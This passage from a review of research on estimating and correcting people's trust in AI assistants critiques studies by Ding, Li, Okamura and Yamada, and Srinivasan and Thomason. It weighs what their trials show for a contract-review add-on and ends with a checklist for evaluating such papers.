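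Some of the measured over-trust also came from timing. The machine score changed before the participant saw the reply, and the human estimate changed only after the participant had rated it. In one session, the observer inserted a fault and the machine score fell to 0.49 while the human estimate stayed at 0.88. The system recorded a gap of 0.38, although the participant had not yet seen the faulty reply. At the next step, after the participant had rated that reply, the human estimate fell to 0.65.

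### What six successful corrections show

The six corrections show that the prototype software could record an over-trusting state, log a correction and calculate a smaller gap afterwards, but not that anyone's trust became more accurate.

Each correction counted as positive evidence about the machine, so it raised the machine score. When the user's trust exceeds that score, this narrows the gap between them unless trust rises at least as much. Trust did rise in three of the six cases. If a user's trust were 0.88 and the machine score 0.49, a correction might raise the score to 0.73 while trust rose to 0.92. The gap would fall from 0.39 to 0.19, although the user would trust the system more than before. If the correction improved the reply, this is fine, because repairing a system is a good way to deal with over-trust. If the observer was mistaken about the improvement, the user is now worse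 calibrated even though the measured gap has narrowed.

Even if the result weren't built in, six cases would be a small sample. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% (one-sided 95% bound). The observer also chose when to step in, and 8 of the 21 interventions of all kinds came within two steps of a drop in the user's trust, which might have recovered anyway. Ding and colleagues say that their results describe the software, not its users, and they propose randomizing the type and timing of interventions in future.

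Their less favorable results are more informative, because users could have reacted differently. A standard warning to verify the output left the human estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The human estimate also stayed the same after 16 of 25 events that lowered the machine score. These results give the contracts firm reason to doubt that a general warning will do much.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that a single gap leaves out too much information. A gap of 0.2 could mean that the user is too trusting, the machine score is too low or the two scales don't match. The add-on would be more useful if it reported the evidence itself, such as "this reviewer accepted 12 flags on negotiated contracts without opening them". A manager could act on that without knowing anyone's trust score.

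### Four tests in order of strength

| Test | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to reported trust | The estimate follows what people say | Whether they act on it |
| Prediction of reliance for new people and tasks, against simple baselines | The estimate anticipates what people do | Whether they should do it |
| Replay of logged decisions | The advice would have been right in past cases | Whether people would follow it |
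| Randomised trial with users | The correction changes decisions | Whether the effect lasts in daily work |

A model can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. For example, a warning that helps everybody would succeed in a trial even if the software issued it at the wrong times. Guo and Yang's model passes a demanding version of the first test, because they tested it on people left out of the initial fitting. Henrique and Santos reach the third test without estimating anyone's trust. CRiDiT is a demonstration and hasn't yet passed any of the tests.

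*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) provides an example of the second test. It uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of several states that can't be observed directly, moves between them with certain probabilities, and behaves differently in each. Suppose people accept the AI's advice 90% of the time in a high-trust state and 40% of the time in a low-trust state. If bad advice gives someone in the high-trust state a 30% chance of dropping to the low-trust state, the model predicts that they will accept the next piece of advice with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%.

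Li and colleagues collected data from 245 people, who each predicted the incomes of 20 strangers with advice from an AI that was right 15 times. Their model worked best with three states. It predicted people's reliance better than logistic regression, two machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh costs against benefits. These comparisons are much more useful than testing against older trust models alone. But everyone did the same kind of task with an equally accurate AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would work for clause reviews.

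Calling the hidden states "trust" is also an interpretation. The model would not distinguish a reviewer who accepts every flag for lack of time from one who trusts the assistant completely, although the two need different corrections. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a similar model with two states, high and low trust, for a robot that can ask its human supervisor for help. Once a robot's behaviour depends on such an estimate, researchers need to test whether the team does better as well as whether the model predicts accurately.

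### What the randomised trials found

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a way to correct users' trust based on their behaviour. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let it look for potholes automatically or inspected an image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable until a storm began and 50% reliable afterwards. People's own inspections were right more than 80% of the time, so manual inspection was the better choice during the storm. If someone chose automatic inspection at least twice in three checkpoints during the storm, the software treated this as over-trust and showed a cue.

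Okamura and Yamada randomly assigned people to receive one of four cues or none. All groups could see an indicator of the drone's reliability throughout. The best cue was a message that read "This choice might not be a good idea." The table compares the group that received this message with the group that received no cue, during the part of the storm when cues could appear.

| | No cue | Verbal cue |
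|---|---|---|
| Share of manual inspections | 22% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% |

Sensitivity measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished damaged road from sound road, with zero meaning no better than chance. The verbal group did significantly better on this measure, but accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups. People who saw only the reliability indicator barely changed their behaviour, so a well-timed verbal cue seems to work better than an indicator that is always visible.

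However, the trial doesn't show that the timing was responsible. No group saw the same message all the time or at random moments, and a simple reminder at the start of the storm might have worked as well. The experimenters also controlled the weather, so the software had information about when manual inspection was better. The contract add-on would have to infer this. The analysis covers only the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time, so the groups being compared may have differed despite the random assignment.

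*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) includes one of the missing comparisons. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 fictitious patients. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the adaptive groups, people whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's next answer. In a separate experiment, those whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the next answer might be wrong. Other groups always or never saw these explanations.

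Compared with no explanations, adaptive supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and adaptive counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. The accuracy of final decisions at those moments also improved by 8% to 20% across the two experiments. Always showing explanations was less helpful, and supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate overall. The approach also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, raising accuracy at moments of low or high trust from 58.4% to 67.8%.

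This is the strongest evidence among these studies that adapting to trust can improve decisions, but it has limitations. The main results cover only moments of low or high trust. Explanations can affect who reaches those moments, so the groups may no longer be comparable. People also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay. In another experiment, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance without any explanation. The adaptive groups also saw fewer explanations than the groups that always saw them, so a better comparison would have been a group that saw as many explanations as the adaptive groups, but at random moments.

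Srinivasan and Thomason asked people for their trust after every case. They also tried five methods of inferring trust from the interaction, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy and confidence, but these largely failed. The best had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust in new sessions, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for finding moments of low or high trust. A method scores 0.5 if, for example, it finds 50 out of 100 such moments and also raises 50 false alarms. An add-on that relied on these methods would often show reviewers the wrong kind of explanation.

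None of these studies tested a complete model that had to do all three jobs without help from users, observers or experimenters.

| Study | Source of the trust estimate | Source of what is warranted | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | The robot's record and occasional ratings | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Hidden states inferred from behaviour | None | None |
| Henrique and Santos | None | An algorithm trained on outcomes | Advice that no user saw |
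| Ding and colleagues | Acceptance of replies and ratings | An observer's labels | Warnings, explanations and corrected replies |
| Okamura and Yamada | Choices between automatic and manual work | Conditions set by the experimenters | Four kinds of cue |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | A rating after every case | Fixed limits on the trust rating | Explanations and pauses |

Srinivasan and Thomason use fixed limits on trust, which show why a model needs to judge whether a user's trust is warranted before trying to change it. They note that high trust may be no problem if the AI is much more accurate than the user. A reviewer who rates the date extractor 9 out of 10 may be perfectly calibrated, and giving them reasons to doubt it would only waste time.

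The firm could run its own trial before paying for the add-on. It would randomly assign old contracts with known answers to one of three conditions: no warnings, warnings timed by the add-on, and the same number of warnings at random moments. It would need about 600 clauses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 76.5% to 83%, and more if each contract supplied several clauses. If the random warnings worked as well as the timed ones, the firm could use a much simpler program.

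### A checklist for reading such a paper

- Which of the three jobs did the model do itself? If users reported their trust or an observer scored the system, ask who would do this in daily work.
- Did the researchers measure how often the system was right on the target task, and how often users were right without it? A benchmark score or users' opinion of their own calibration is not enough.
- Does "trust" mean a rating or a behaviour? A model that predicts one may not predict the other.
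- Did the test use new people, new cases and a new kind of task? Look for cases that appear in both the training and the test data.
- Did the model beat simple rules, such as repeating the last rating, always predicting acceptance, always following the AI or giving the same forecast every time?
- Did the researchers choose the algorithm and thresholds before seeing the test results?
- Could the result have come out differently? If an action raises the system's score by definition, a smaller trust gap afterwards proves nothing about the user.
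- Does the measure of miscalibration count errors that neither the person nor the AI could have avoided?
- Did users see the correction, and did a comparison group get the same correction at random times?
- How many people dropped out, and from which groups?
- Did final decisions improve, after allowing for the cost of different errors? More switching or a better trust score can go along with worse decisions.
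- How soon does the model need to know whether an output was right? If the answer is "immediately", it may suit payment dates but not missed clauses.
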